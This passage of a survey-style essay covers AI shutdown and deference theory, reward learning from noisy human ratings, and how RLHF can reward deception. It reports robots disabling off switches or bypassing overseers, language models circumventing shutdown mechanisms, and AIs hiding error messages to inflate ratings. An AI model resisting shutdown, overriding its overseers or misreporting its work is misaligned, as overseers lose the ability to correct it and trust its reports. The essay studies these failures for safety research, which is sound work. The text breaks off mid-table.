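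A designer can still be cautious by ruling out the most extreme overseers. If tests showed that no supervisor on a team errs more than 20% of the time, a robot that planned for the worst of them would expect at least 5 from waiting, so it would defer. The safety of the switch would then depend on the tests being right.

### Obedience over many orders

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extends the problem to a robot that receives a long series of orders. The paper represents the human's preferences as weights on features of the outcome. She knows these weights, and the robot infers them from her orders. It can then either follow her latest order or do what it estimates she would prefer.

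"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that the best possible robot is blindly obedient if and only if the human is rational. If she errs at random, the robot gradually learns her preferences better than any single order expresses them, and eventually follows only her correct orders. In the one-action example, this is like the robot's own error rate falling from 30% towards zero, so that fewer and fewer overseers are accurate enough to be worth waiting for. The less rational the human, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying her, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

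So far this is an argument for disobedience, but it assumes that the robot has the right model of the human. Milli and colleagues examine two ways for the model to be wrong:

- *The robot misjudges how often she errs.* This can mislead the theoretically optimal robot. It doesn't affect a simpler one that uses the *maximum likelihood estimate*, the weights under which her orders were most probable. Assuming a different level of error only multiplies all the estimated weights by the same number, so the same action still comes out best.
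- *The robot doesn't know about something she cares about.* Imagine a car that ranks routes by time and fuel, whose owner orders it to take the scenic road. If that road is slower and uses more fuel, no weights on time and fuel could make it the best route, so the car will never obey. In simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than necessary, but still did better than blind obedience.

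Milli and colleagues use the maximum likelihood robot to detect missing features. With a correct list of features, this robot should follow almost any first order it receives, because nearly every order is best under some set of weights. So they make the robot obey for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and then calculate what share of those orders it would have followed if each had come first. If the share is well below 100%, the robot's list of features is probably incomplete, and it keeps obeying. With this check, the robot did better when features were missing and just as well when they weren't. Milli and colleagues advise designers to err towards obedience until their models of people improve.

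All of this assumes a human with stable preferences and random errors. If she kept making the same mistake, the robot would learn it as a preference.

### A mistake in the robot

An off switch is most useful when the designers have got something wrong. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that in such cases the AI can lose its incentive to obey, even if the overseer is almost perfect.

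In his example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot believes that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. The faulty robot treats the human's orders as evidence about which of the two values is correct. But both are greater than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever she tells it. She therefore loses 50 in 5% of all cases, or 2.5 on average. She can never gain more than 2, so her expected payoff is negative whatever she does.

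Giving her an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects 0 from shutting down and at least 2 from carrying on. The equivalent in the earlier example is a robot that records the −10 outcome as +10. It would expect 10 from acting in every case, so an overseer who pressed the switch would seem to the robot to be making a mistake.

The theorems about deference don't apply here because they require the robot's beliefs about the payoff to be correct. Carey therefore prefers a shutdown mechanism that works even if everything else in the robot is wrong. If the robot is hard-coded to obey a shutdown command, the human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it starts the risky one. She then earns 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can reach the risky action's result by a route where the command doesn't work, it will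 take that route.

Carey shows that compensating the robot for the reward it loses by shutting down is a fragile remedy. The compensation works if avoiding the switch leaves the robot with even slightly less reward than approaching it. But the robot will take the switch apart if it can gain even a trivial reward from the components.

He also doubts that a trial period would catch every error. Suppose a bug makes the robot treat two actions as the same, one good and one bad. When the human chooses the good one, the robot records that she did what it predicted. It passes the trial with a perfect score and then always does the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, it will ignore shutdown commands forever.

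Carey's own goal is a small shutdown module whose code engineers can verify, attached to a robot with no incentive to remove it. This would require much less of the human than the off-switch game does. She would have to notice a problem and give the command in time, but the robot wouldn't need an accurate model of her errors.

### When each side knows something different

The off-switch game also assumes that the human knows at least as much as the robot about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that a robot with information the human lacks may have good reason to bypass her, even if she is perfectly rational.

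In their example, a human wants an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has a piece of code that works on only one version, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crash) |
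| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the AI always asks, she should allow the code on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average, and refuse it on version 1.0, where it is worth −1, which gives them an expected payoff of 1. They do better if the AI runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. The older code is worth 3 or −1, so running it without asking has a positive expected payoff, and her answer about the newer code prevents the crash. The expected payoff rises to $(3 - 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75$, and no other pair of policies does as well.

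Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without loss if it has no relevant information that the human lacks. If the human has no relevant information that the AI lacks, the AI never needs to defer. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the human more information or the AI less can make the AI defer less often. This is because waiting also signals what the AI knows, as when asking about the code reveals that it is the newer kind, and a change in what either side knows can make new uses of that signal worthwhile. Giving the human more information never lowers the best payoff the two can achieve, so a designer who looks only at results might not notice that oversight has weakened.

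If the AI could tell her which code it has, deferring would be best again. She would run the code only when it matched her system, for an expected payoff of $(3 + 5)/4 = 2$. Deferring is best in general if the AI can communicate everything it has observed, but Garber and colleagues show that a limited channel can make the AI defer less.

They assume that there is no penalty for asking. In the one-action example, even a perfect overseer is worth waiting for only if the penalty per question is less than 3, and each 10 percentage points of error lower that limit by 1. Benavoli and colleagues prove that with any penalty for asking, a robot that is certain of the payoff never asks, even if the human is rational.

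Deference also depends on the overseer being the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, find out the payoff for itself and then decide. In the example, research that used no resources and was always accurate would be worth 7 to the robot, while waiting is worth $7 - 10e$, so the robot would prefer research to waiting for any overseer who ever makes mistakes.

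### Making deference part of the goal

A designer can reward deference directly instead of relying on it to follow from the robot's goal of helping. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives an agent five separate goals, in order of priority: wait for approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and do its task. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of the five, with weights far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for failing to wait.

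The one-action example shows this effect if we keep only the first and last goals, with weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_5$. The agent scores +1 on deference if it waits and −1 if it acts, so waiting is worth $\alpha_1 + \alpha_5(7 - 10e)$ and acting is worth $-\alpha_1 + 4\alpha_5$. Even if the overseer is always wrong, waiting scores higher as long as $\alpha_1$ is more than 3.5 times $\alpha_5$. Nayebi's theorem uses a larger gap between the weights to cover all five goals, and holds for any error rate and any division of information between the human and the AI.

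This agent waits for the worst overseer, even though waiting for her is worth −3. Nayebi proves that a perfectly corrigible agent can be harmful on average, and that an agent can be beneficial on average without being corrigible. To show that his agent does no harm on average, he has to assume *vigilance*, meaning that the human always switches the agent off when, given what she knows, acting looks worse than shutting down. He also assumes that shutting down is not itself harmful on average. In the example, a vigilant overseer never allows the −10 action. She may also block every good action, in which case the agent achieves nothing but also does no damage. The result therefore depends on the human's judgement about what to approve, rather than the agent's judgement about whether to wait.

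The agent also waits whenever it can, so someone has to review every action. That is reasonable for a few important decisions, but reviewing thousands of small steps would be exhausting.

Nayebi extends the guarantee to agents that work over many rounds and learn the five goals imperfectly. The probability of a violation is at most proportional to the size of the errors in learning and planning, but the bound includes the factor $(\gamma^{-T} - 1)/(\gamma^{-1} - 1)$, which grows quickly with the number of rounds $T$ for a fixed discount factor $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this factor is about 170 for 100 rounds and about 2.3 million for 1,000, so the bound is useful over long tasks only if the errors are tiny. The matching guarantee of benefit is informative only if the agent's lowest expected task reward while behaving safely is at least as high as the largest reward possible in a single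 step, and few real tasks would meet that condition.

Nayebi also shows that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever violate these rules. One could build an agent that misbehaves only if some other program eventually stops, and no general method can predict whether a program will stop. But it is feasible to check an agent's behavior over a fixed number of steps.

Benavoli and colleagues keep the robot's single aim of serving the human, but change how it represents what she wants. In their version of the game, the human first tells the robot which options she prefers, and the robot estimates her payoffs from these answers. They prove that if she makes random errors, the robot has a reason to defer only if it is uncertain about her payoffs. A robot that relies on a single best estimate sees nothing to gain from deferring, because she might choose the option it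 thinks is worse. In 1,000 simulations, a robot of this kind never deferred, while robots that kept track of their uncertainty often did.

People can also look erratic without making mistakes. Someone who can't compare two options may choose one today and the other tomorrow if a questionnaire forces a choice. A robot that assumes all options are comparable will treat this as a mistake, and if it is certain of her payoffs, it will stop deferring to her. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people answer that two options are incomparable, and giving the robot several payoff functions instead of one. They show that the earlier results still hold, including that a robot never does better by bypassing a rational human. This partly answers the objection that some values can't be measured on a common scale, though the robot still has to learn each payoff function correctly.

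For shutdown itself, they want obedience to come before everything else. They cite an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes circumvented a shutdown mechanism to finish a series of tasks. A fixed bonus for obeying can't rule this out, because a long enough series of tasks would be worth more than the bonus. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because every obedient plan would then be infinitely valuable and the robot couldn't tell good work from bad. Instead, they have the robot rank plans first by whether they follow the shutdown instruction, and consider the task only to break ties.

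They recommend building this ranking into the robot. If the robot learned the ranking from examples that didn't record whether the human had asked for a shutdown, it would conclude that people generally like or dislike shutdowns, and would try to cause or prevent them accordingly.

In this model, the human errs only in her judgements about the task. Benavoli and colleagues assume that a shutdown instruction is simple enough for her to get right every time. They also assume that she reports her preferences honestly, arguing that she gains nothing by misleading a robot that serves only her. They accept that the honesty assumption may fail with several people, and that their guarantees don't hold if the human and the AI have different beliefs about the world, as in Garber and colleagues' game.

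A self-driving car that puts shutdown first would stop even when the person asking is a toddler riding in it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) avoids this by requiring an AI to accept shutdown requests only in specified circumstances. It also lets the AI encourage people to shut it down if carrying on would lead to catastrophe, which earlier definitions forbade. The designers then have to specify those circumstances in advance, and if the car decides for itself whether its passenger is competent, it must again estimate how often she makes mistakes.

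## Can an AI recover what people want from their noisy choices?

The theorems about deference start with a robot that already has some idea of what its overseer wants. In practice that idea usually comes from people's choices, as in RLHF. To fit a reward function to raters' comparisons, developers have to assume a model of how choices follow from preferences, and they usually use the Boltzmann formula.

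### From percentages to rewards

With only two options, the formula depends only on the difference between their rewards. A rater prefers A to B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\beta\,(r(A) - r(B))\big)} .$$

This is the *Bradley–Terry model*. As *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains, developers normally fit the reward function by maximum likelihood, which here means choosing the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. With enough data, this amounts to solving the formula for the rewards:

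$$r(A) - r(B) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{1 - P(A \succ B)} .$$

With $\beta = 1$, if raters prefer A to B 73% of the time, A is worth 1 more than B. If they prefer B to C 95% of the time, B is worth 3 more than C. A is then worth 4 more than C, so raters should prefer it to C 98% of the time. If most of them preferred C to A, no set of scores could fit their choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes such cycles to raters judging different pairs by different features, such as price for one pair of phones and the camera for another.

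The comparisons don't determine the rationality parameter $\beta$, because doubling $\beta$ and halving all the rewards leaves every probability unchanged. As with Milli and colleagues' maximum likelihood robot, this does no harm if all raters share the same $\beta$. Raters differ, though, and a common remedy is to give each of them a separate $\beta$. This still gives each rater the same $\beta$ in every context, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out, so it would not fit someone who is careful about code and careless about poetry.

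*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that if the model of how people choose is exactly right, unlimited comparisons between complete attempts at a task determine the total reward of every possible attempt, up to a constant added to all of them. The constant doesn't change which policy is best, so the developers can find the policy that people want.

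The rewards for single steps may remain ambiguous. A reward function could add a bonus when the agent enters a room and subtract it, adjusted for discounting, when the agent leaves. This would be hard to detect from the total rewards, because the totals for all attempts with the same starting point would change by the same amount. This is called *potential shaping*, and it is harmless as long as the discount factor is right.

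A rater who makes Boltzmann errors provides more information than one who never errs. Suppose an AI has to choose between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C. A perfect rater would reveal only that A is better than B and B is better than C, which isn't enough to decide. The percentages above show that B is the better choice, because it is worth 3 more than C, while the coin toss is worth on average only 2 more than C.

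Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the precise form of the errors. If raters instead pick the worse option 10% of the time, however bad it is, all three comparisons come out at 90 to 10. If the developers collect equal numbers of each comparison, the fitted model puts B exactly halfway between A and C, whatever B's real value.

### Errors that cancel and errors that stay

Suppose each rater has a 70% chance of picking the better of two answers, independently of the others. The probability that a majority of 101 raters picks the worse one is

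$$\sum_{k=51}^{101} \binom{101}{k}\, 0.3^{k}\, 0.7^{101-k} \approx 0.000013 ,$$

or about 1 in 77,000. The raters also reveal how much better the answer is. With $\beta = 1$, a 70% share corresponds to a difference of $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. An estimate from 101 raters will typically be off by about 0.2, and four times as many raters would halve that error.

Now suppose that raters overvalue length, and judge every long answer as if it were worth $b$ more than it is. They prefer a long answer $L$ to a short answer $S$ with probability

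$$P(L \succ S) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\beta\,(r(L) + b - r(S))\big)} .$$

Raters who overvalue long answers by $b$ make the same choices that unbiased raters would make if long answers really were worth $b$ more. The Bradley–Terry model therefore fits the data perfectly, and unlimited comparisons recover the reward plus $b$ for long answers and the reward alone for short ones. Testing the model's fit would not reveal this error.

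If $\beta = 1$, $b = 1$ and the short answer is really better by 0.5, each rater has a 62% chance of choosing the long one, and a majority of 101 raters chooses it more than 99% of the time.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that when some raters work in distress, the bias they share can survive averaging over a large pool and enter the learned reward. In the length example, if a fifth of the raters have the bonus of 1 and the rest have none, the pool chooses the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time. The fitted reward then contains a bonus of about 0.18, however large the pool becomes.

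The fitted scores can also mislead if the choices don't fit the model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four answers, two of one kind and two of another. The log-odds of the raters' choices, averaged over comparisons between the two kinds, favour the first kind, but the best-fitting scores give the second kind a higher average. Pooling people who want different things is also a problem. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof that comparisons of two answers can't identify the types of rater in a mixed group, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary.

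### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no algorithm can separate the raters' bias from their reward using behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills, biases and blunders. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$.

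Any reward function can explain any policy $\pi$, because there is always a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward function it is given. In one published example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. Her call fits two explanations that give her opposite goals. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confident manner that his hand is stronger.

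The length bias is a milder case. Raters who value quality and overrate length make the same choices as raters who value both.

Scientists usually choose among theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both $p$ and $R$. In any reasonable programming language, three absurd explanations are then about as simple as an explanation can be:

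- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- She gets a reward for whatever she does, and chooses perfectly.
- She gets a penalty for whatever she does, and always chooses the worst option.

Each of these explanations takes little more than a description of her behaviour, which any correct explanation has to contain anyway. The true explanation would also have to include where she goes wrong and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full account of such a person would need to include how strong the effect is for chocolate and for wine. Their argument that the true explanation is longer is informal, unlike the rest.

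They also prove that reversing both the planner and the reward function gives another explanation of about the same length, since it adds only two minus signs. We therefore can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite by choosing the simpler explanation.

Watching her for longer wouldn't help either, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation. So Everitt and colleagues' theorem about arbitrarily corrupted rewards applies here too, and the AI's worst-case regret is at least half the maximum.

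### Do modest assumptions suffice?

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and these judgements often agree, so people must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a minimal set of them, together with enough data, would let an AI infer the rest.

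One good reply to the absurd explanations is to assume only that a person is always most likely to take the best action. This rules out someone who always chooses the worst option. More usefully, Skalse and Abate (2022) show in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if a person meets this condition and has some chance of taking every other action, an algorithm that assumes Boltzmann errors will still correctly identify the best policies, even if her errors follow a completely different pattern.

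But the length bias violates this condition, because the raters choose the worse answer 62% of the time. To correct the bias, the developers need a more specific assumption, such as that padding has no value. Under that assumption, they can add empty phrases to copies of some answers and ask raters to compare the copies with the originals. If raters prefer the padded copy 73% of the time, they are giving the padding a bonus of 1. The developers can subtract this bonus, provided that real answers get the same bonus for their length.

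They could never have learned from the comparisons that padding is worthless. They would also need an assumption like this for every bias, including those nobody has noticed. Modest assumptions are therefore enough to rule out perverse readings of human behaviour, but I see no modest, general assumption that would correct systematic errors.

### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Skalse and Abate study inverse reinforcement learning, where the data are demonstrations instead of comparisons, and ask which differences between the assumed person and the real one are harmless. Their condition for finding the best policies is the same permissive one as above. But training often stops short of the best policy, so it would be safer to learn a reward function that ranks all policies correctly. The only mistake in the Boltzmann model that doesn't affect this ranking is a wrong value of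 $\beta$. An algorithm that assumes people never err tolerates no difference between the assumed person and the real one, even for finding the best policies.

A wrong discount factor is harmful by either standard. Suppose a reward function gives a reward of 990 for entering a room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty is worth $0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 990$ on entry, so it cancels the reward and the room has no effect on behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.98, the penalty is worth only 980, so passing through the room gives a net reward of 10. An algorithm that assumes 0.99 can't determine from behaviour whether the reward function includes this reward and penalty, although they would change the behaviour of anyone who discounts at 0.98. Multiplying both by a thousand would raise the net reward with a discount factor of 0.98 to 10,000.

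For this reason, even a small mistake can lead the AI to learn a badly wrong reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1. They prove that any error in the discount factor or in how actions are assumed to affect the world, however small, can put the learned reward at least 0.5 from the true one, which means the two are nearly unrelated.

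They also prove that tiny differences in behaviour can correspond to very different rewards. Someone who picks A 50.1% of the time and someone who picks it 49.9% of the time behave almost identically but have opposite preferences. Confusing them would matter little if both were nearly indifferent, but people with strong preferences and very noisy choices (a very low $\beta$) would produce the same data.

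*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, although it begins with an equally bad case. It considers actions on a continuous scale, such as the setting of a dial. Suppose the algorithm sees someone choose 0.7314, and people with one extreme preference are unusually likely to choose numbers in a tiny range around 0.7314. The range is so narrow that this barely changes their overall behaviour, so a model that leaves it out is almost perfect. But an algorithm using that model will miss that this one choice is strong evidence for the extreme preference. Hong and colleagues prove that for any dataset there is some human like this, whose behaviour is as close to the assumed model as one likes and whose reward the algorithm gets badly wrong.

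They consider such people unlikely, because the habit has to match the data exactly. Their positive result excludes them with a condition called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, as the reward for something rises, an action that has become less popular must not become popular again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never make them switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

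$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi) \big] .$$

The left side is the expected squared error in the reward parameters $\theta$. On the right side, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the person's real policy $\pi^*$ is from the assumed policy $\tilde\pi$, averaged over the situations she encounters, and $c$ measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving this average divergence halves the bound.

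Hong and colleagues tested this with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, so an algorithm that assumed near-perfect play inferred the wrong landing spot. The error shrank as the researchers brought the assumed model closer to the players' real behaviour, with no sign of a sudden failure.

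The two pairs of results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that this is false in most real cases, and that log-concavity is an opaque condition. In Lunar Lander, the only unknown was the horizontal position of the pad, so a reward function with entry bonuses and exit penalties was not among the candidates. The optimistic result is therefore most convincing when designers know the form of the reward and are missing only a few numbers. The condition is much harder to justify for a chatbot's reward model, which is a large neural network that can represent far more functions.

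The guarantee can be weak even where the condition holds. Hong and colleagues also bound the effect of a wrong discount factor on $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, their bound is 400, which is far too large to be useful.

Improving the model of the person can still be worthwhile. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann errors harmed inference much more than the irrationality itself did. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead, so she walked to a nearby reward instead of a better one farther away. An algorithm that assumed Boltzmann errors inferred that the distant reward couldn't be much better. It would not have made that inference if it had modeled her short-sightedness.

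### Raters who see only part of what happened

All these models assume that raters know what they are judging. But a software assistant may run hundreds of commands in the background while its user sees only a summary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) extends the Boltzmann model to such cases. The rater sees some observations, forms a belief about what happened, and compares the AI's attempts by the reward she expects under that belief. Ordinary RLHF treats her choices as judgements of what actually happened, so it trains the AI to do whatever looks best to her.

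In one example, an AI that installs software can hide the error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. Suppose a successful installation is worth 7, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because it takes longer to find. If half of all attempts fail, installing openly is worth $(7 - 5)/2 = 1$ on average, while hiding the errors is worth $(7 - 6)/2 = 0.5$.

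When the log doesn't mention the software, the rater can't tell whether the AI hid a failure or never tried. Never trying would be worth 0. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, she values the empty log at −0.6. Hiding errors then seems to her to be worth $(7 - 0.6)/2 = 3.2$, so RLHF trains the AI to hide them. RLHF would stop doing so only if she put the chance of a hidden failure above 5/6.

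Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The AI leads the rater to overestimate its work more than the best policy would, and so gets better ratings. A trusting rater encourages this. A suspicious rater encourages the opposite failure, *overjustification*, where the AI gives up real value to stop her from underestimating its work. In their second example, a successful installation leaves nothing in the log by default. If the rater takes an empty log to mean that the AI did nothing, the AI learns to print a long report that she would rather not read.

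They prove that, in a certain sense, these are the only two ways to go wrong. If what happens fully determines what the rater sees, then a policy that is best according to RLHF but not in reality must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that is best in reality but not according to RLHF. The proof doesn't require the AI to intend deception, or the rater to make errors beyond those caused by Boltzmann noise and her beliefs about what she can't see.

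Developers who knew exactly what the rater believed could interpret her choices better, but they still could not always work out what she wanted. In the first example, a successful installation looks the same to her whether or not the AI suppressed error messages, so her choices reveal only an average of the values she places on the two cases. If she considers both equally likely and the average is 7, the values could be 7 and 7, or they could be 0 without suppression and 14 with it. An AI that adopted the second pair would suppress the messages. In the second example, her choices determine all the rewards up to a constant. Lang and colleagues show that when there is no such ambiguity, small errors in the developers' model of her beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward.

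In four simulated cases based on these examples, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. A version with the correct model of the rater's beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a person's beliefs in terms of features that the person cares about, because nobody could write down their beliefs about every possible sequence of events. The paper cites an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters who watched on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the developers knew that the raters believed they had seen a grasp, they could attribute the approval to grasping rather than hovering.

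Suppose a rater cares about whether a robot grasps a ball and whether it knocks over a cup. She gives 5 to a video in which she believes it only grasped the ball, and 3 to one in which she believes it did both. Grasping the ball is worth 5 to her and knocking over the cup −2, even if she was wrong about what happened in both videos. But if she believed in every video that the robot had done both or had done neither, the developers would learn only that the two together are worth 3. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if the combinations of features the rater believes she has seen are varied enough to reconstruct every combination that can occur.

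The developers don't need to know her exact features if they have a richer set that can reproduce hers by weighted sums and is itself free of ambiguity. Lang and Forré suggest taking such a set from the internal representations of a large AI model, but they have not tested this.

Raters also have beliefs about what an AI will do next. According to *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), a rater may prefer the start of a risky route because she assumes the trained AI will complete it perfectly. If the AI is less capable than she expected, her preference can make the final policy worse. In the paper's study with human participants, people's beliefs about an AI's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred.

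## Why can a merely noisy overseer fail as badly as a hostile one?

The Boltzmann model takes a person's options as given, but an AI trained on an overseer's approval influences which options she sees. Developers usually measure her error rate on ordinary answers, while training makes highly rated answers more common, including those she rated highly by mistake. The AI therefore drifts towards answers she overrates, even if she is honest and careful.

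### One answer in a thousand

Suppose a rater scores answers from 0 to 10 and is accurate except on one answer in 1,000, which is bad but looks so impressive that she gives it a 10. Nothing else scores above 9. If developers pick the best-rated of $n$ answers, the chance that they pick one of her mistakes is $1 - 0.999^n$:

| Answers to choose from | Chance of picking a mistake |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
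| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

A saboteur who deliberately gave a 10 to one bad answer in 1,000 would produce exactly the same percentages.

Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. A common method maximizes the average rating minus $\tau$ times a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour. The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is the answer's rating. If every correctly rated answer scores 5, the misrated ones make up 1.2% of the trained model's answers at $\tau = 2$, 13% at $\tau = 1$ and 96% at $\tau = 0.5$.

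The damage depends on what share of answers deserve top marks. If one answer in 100 deserved a 10, only one in 11 top-rated answers would have been rated too highly, however many answers the developers chose from. If one in a million did, almost all top-rated answers would have been rated too highly. The same rater's top marks are therefore much less reliable on tasks where good work is rare.

It also matters whether her errors are random or systematic. Either kind can make a bad answer the best-rated of 10,000. But training can't teach the AI to cause random lapses of attention, because nothing in the answers predicts them. If something in an answer misleads her, the AI can learn to produce more answers like it.

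This is a problem for guarantees that limit the number of false labels, like Ni and Lai's. A developer who measured an error rate of 0.1% might allow for 1,000 false labels in a million. Once the AI learned which answers mislead the rater, most of the million could be false. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* notes that developers can always observe which questions a trained system puts to people. They can then measure people's errors on those questions if they have a better source of answers, such as a team of experts with more time.

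### Small errors and enormous ones

Rating errors usually vary in size, and the effect of selecting highly rated answers depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write an answer's rating as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is its true quality and $X$ is the error. They study the average true quality of answers rated at least $t$.

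An error is *light-tailed* if the probability of a large error falls at least exponentially with its size, and *heavy-tailed* if it falls more slowly than that. Kwa and colleagues prove two contrasting results for errors that are independent of quality:

- If the errors have sufficiently light tails and quality has no upper limit, then $\mathbb{E}[V \mid U \ge t]$ grows without limit as $t$ rises.
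- If the errors have heavy tails, sufficiently heavier than those of quality, then $\mathbb{E}[V \mid U \ge t]$ approaches $\mathbb{E}[V]$. The selected answers end up no better than average.

If the overseer's errors have light tails, an extremely high rating usually means that quality and error are both fairly high, because one enormous error would be much less likely. If the errors have heavy tails, one enormous error is the more likely explanation, and that error is unrelated to quality.

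For example, suppose quality and the light-tailed errors each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The heavy-tailed errors exceed $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ for any $x$ above 1, so their standard deviation is slightly smaller, at 0.87. The table shows the average quality of the selected answers.

| Answers kept | Light-tailed errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
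| Best-rated 10% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Best-rated 1% | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Best-rated 0.1% | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Best-rated one in a million | 3.5 | 0.03 |

A developer who tested both raters by keeping the best 10% would see almost no difference between them.

Kwa and colleagues also show that penalizing a model for moving away from its original behaviour may not help. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, the same measure $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ that Hong and colleagues used to compare a person's real policy with the assumed one. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average rating with an arbitrarily small divergence. In the example above, errors of more than a million affect one answer in $10^{18}$. A model that produced such answers one time in 100,000 would raise its average rating by at least 10, at a divergence of only 0.0003. The other 99.999% of its answers would be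 the same as before, so no better. The theorem proves that such a policy exists, but not that training would find it.

The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to be light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of the models would rate extremely highly. The highest-rated text they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and the original language model was astronomically unlikely to write it. A model that wrote this text 1% of the time would have an average rating about 0.02 higher and a divergence of 13 from the original model.

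Light-tailed errors are not enough, though. The reassuring theorem also requires errors to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors violate this. In their example, quality again has a standard deviation of 1. The rater is exactly right about answers with quality above 1 or below −1, but her errors on middling answers have a standard deviation of 2. Her errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. But a rating of 8 requires either quality of 8 or an error of about 7 on a middling answer, and the error is billions of times more likely. Even the strictest selection therefore can't raise average quality much above 1.

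### Training on human approval

The best-known test of this mechanism on people is an early study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models on two tasks and asked people to judge the results. In the first task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem.

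For the passages, Wen and colleagues used two reward models. One imitated people who had evaluated such arguments with no time limit, and the other learned from users' general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because evaluators in a pilot study typically wrote two or three simple tests. This reward agreed with people's judgements almost as well as two people agreed with each other.

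The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. For each task, they judged answers to 250 questions from the models before and after training. They didn't know which version had written an answer, and they earned more when they judged correctly. The *false positive rate* is how often they accepted a wrong answer, calculated on questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

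| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
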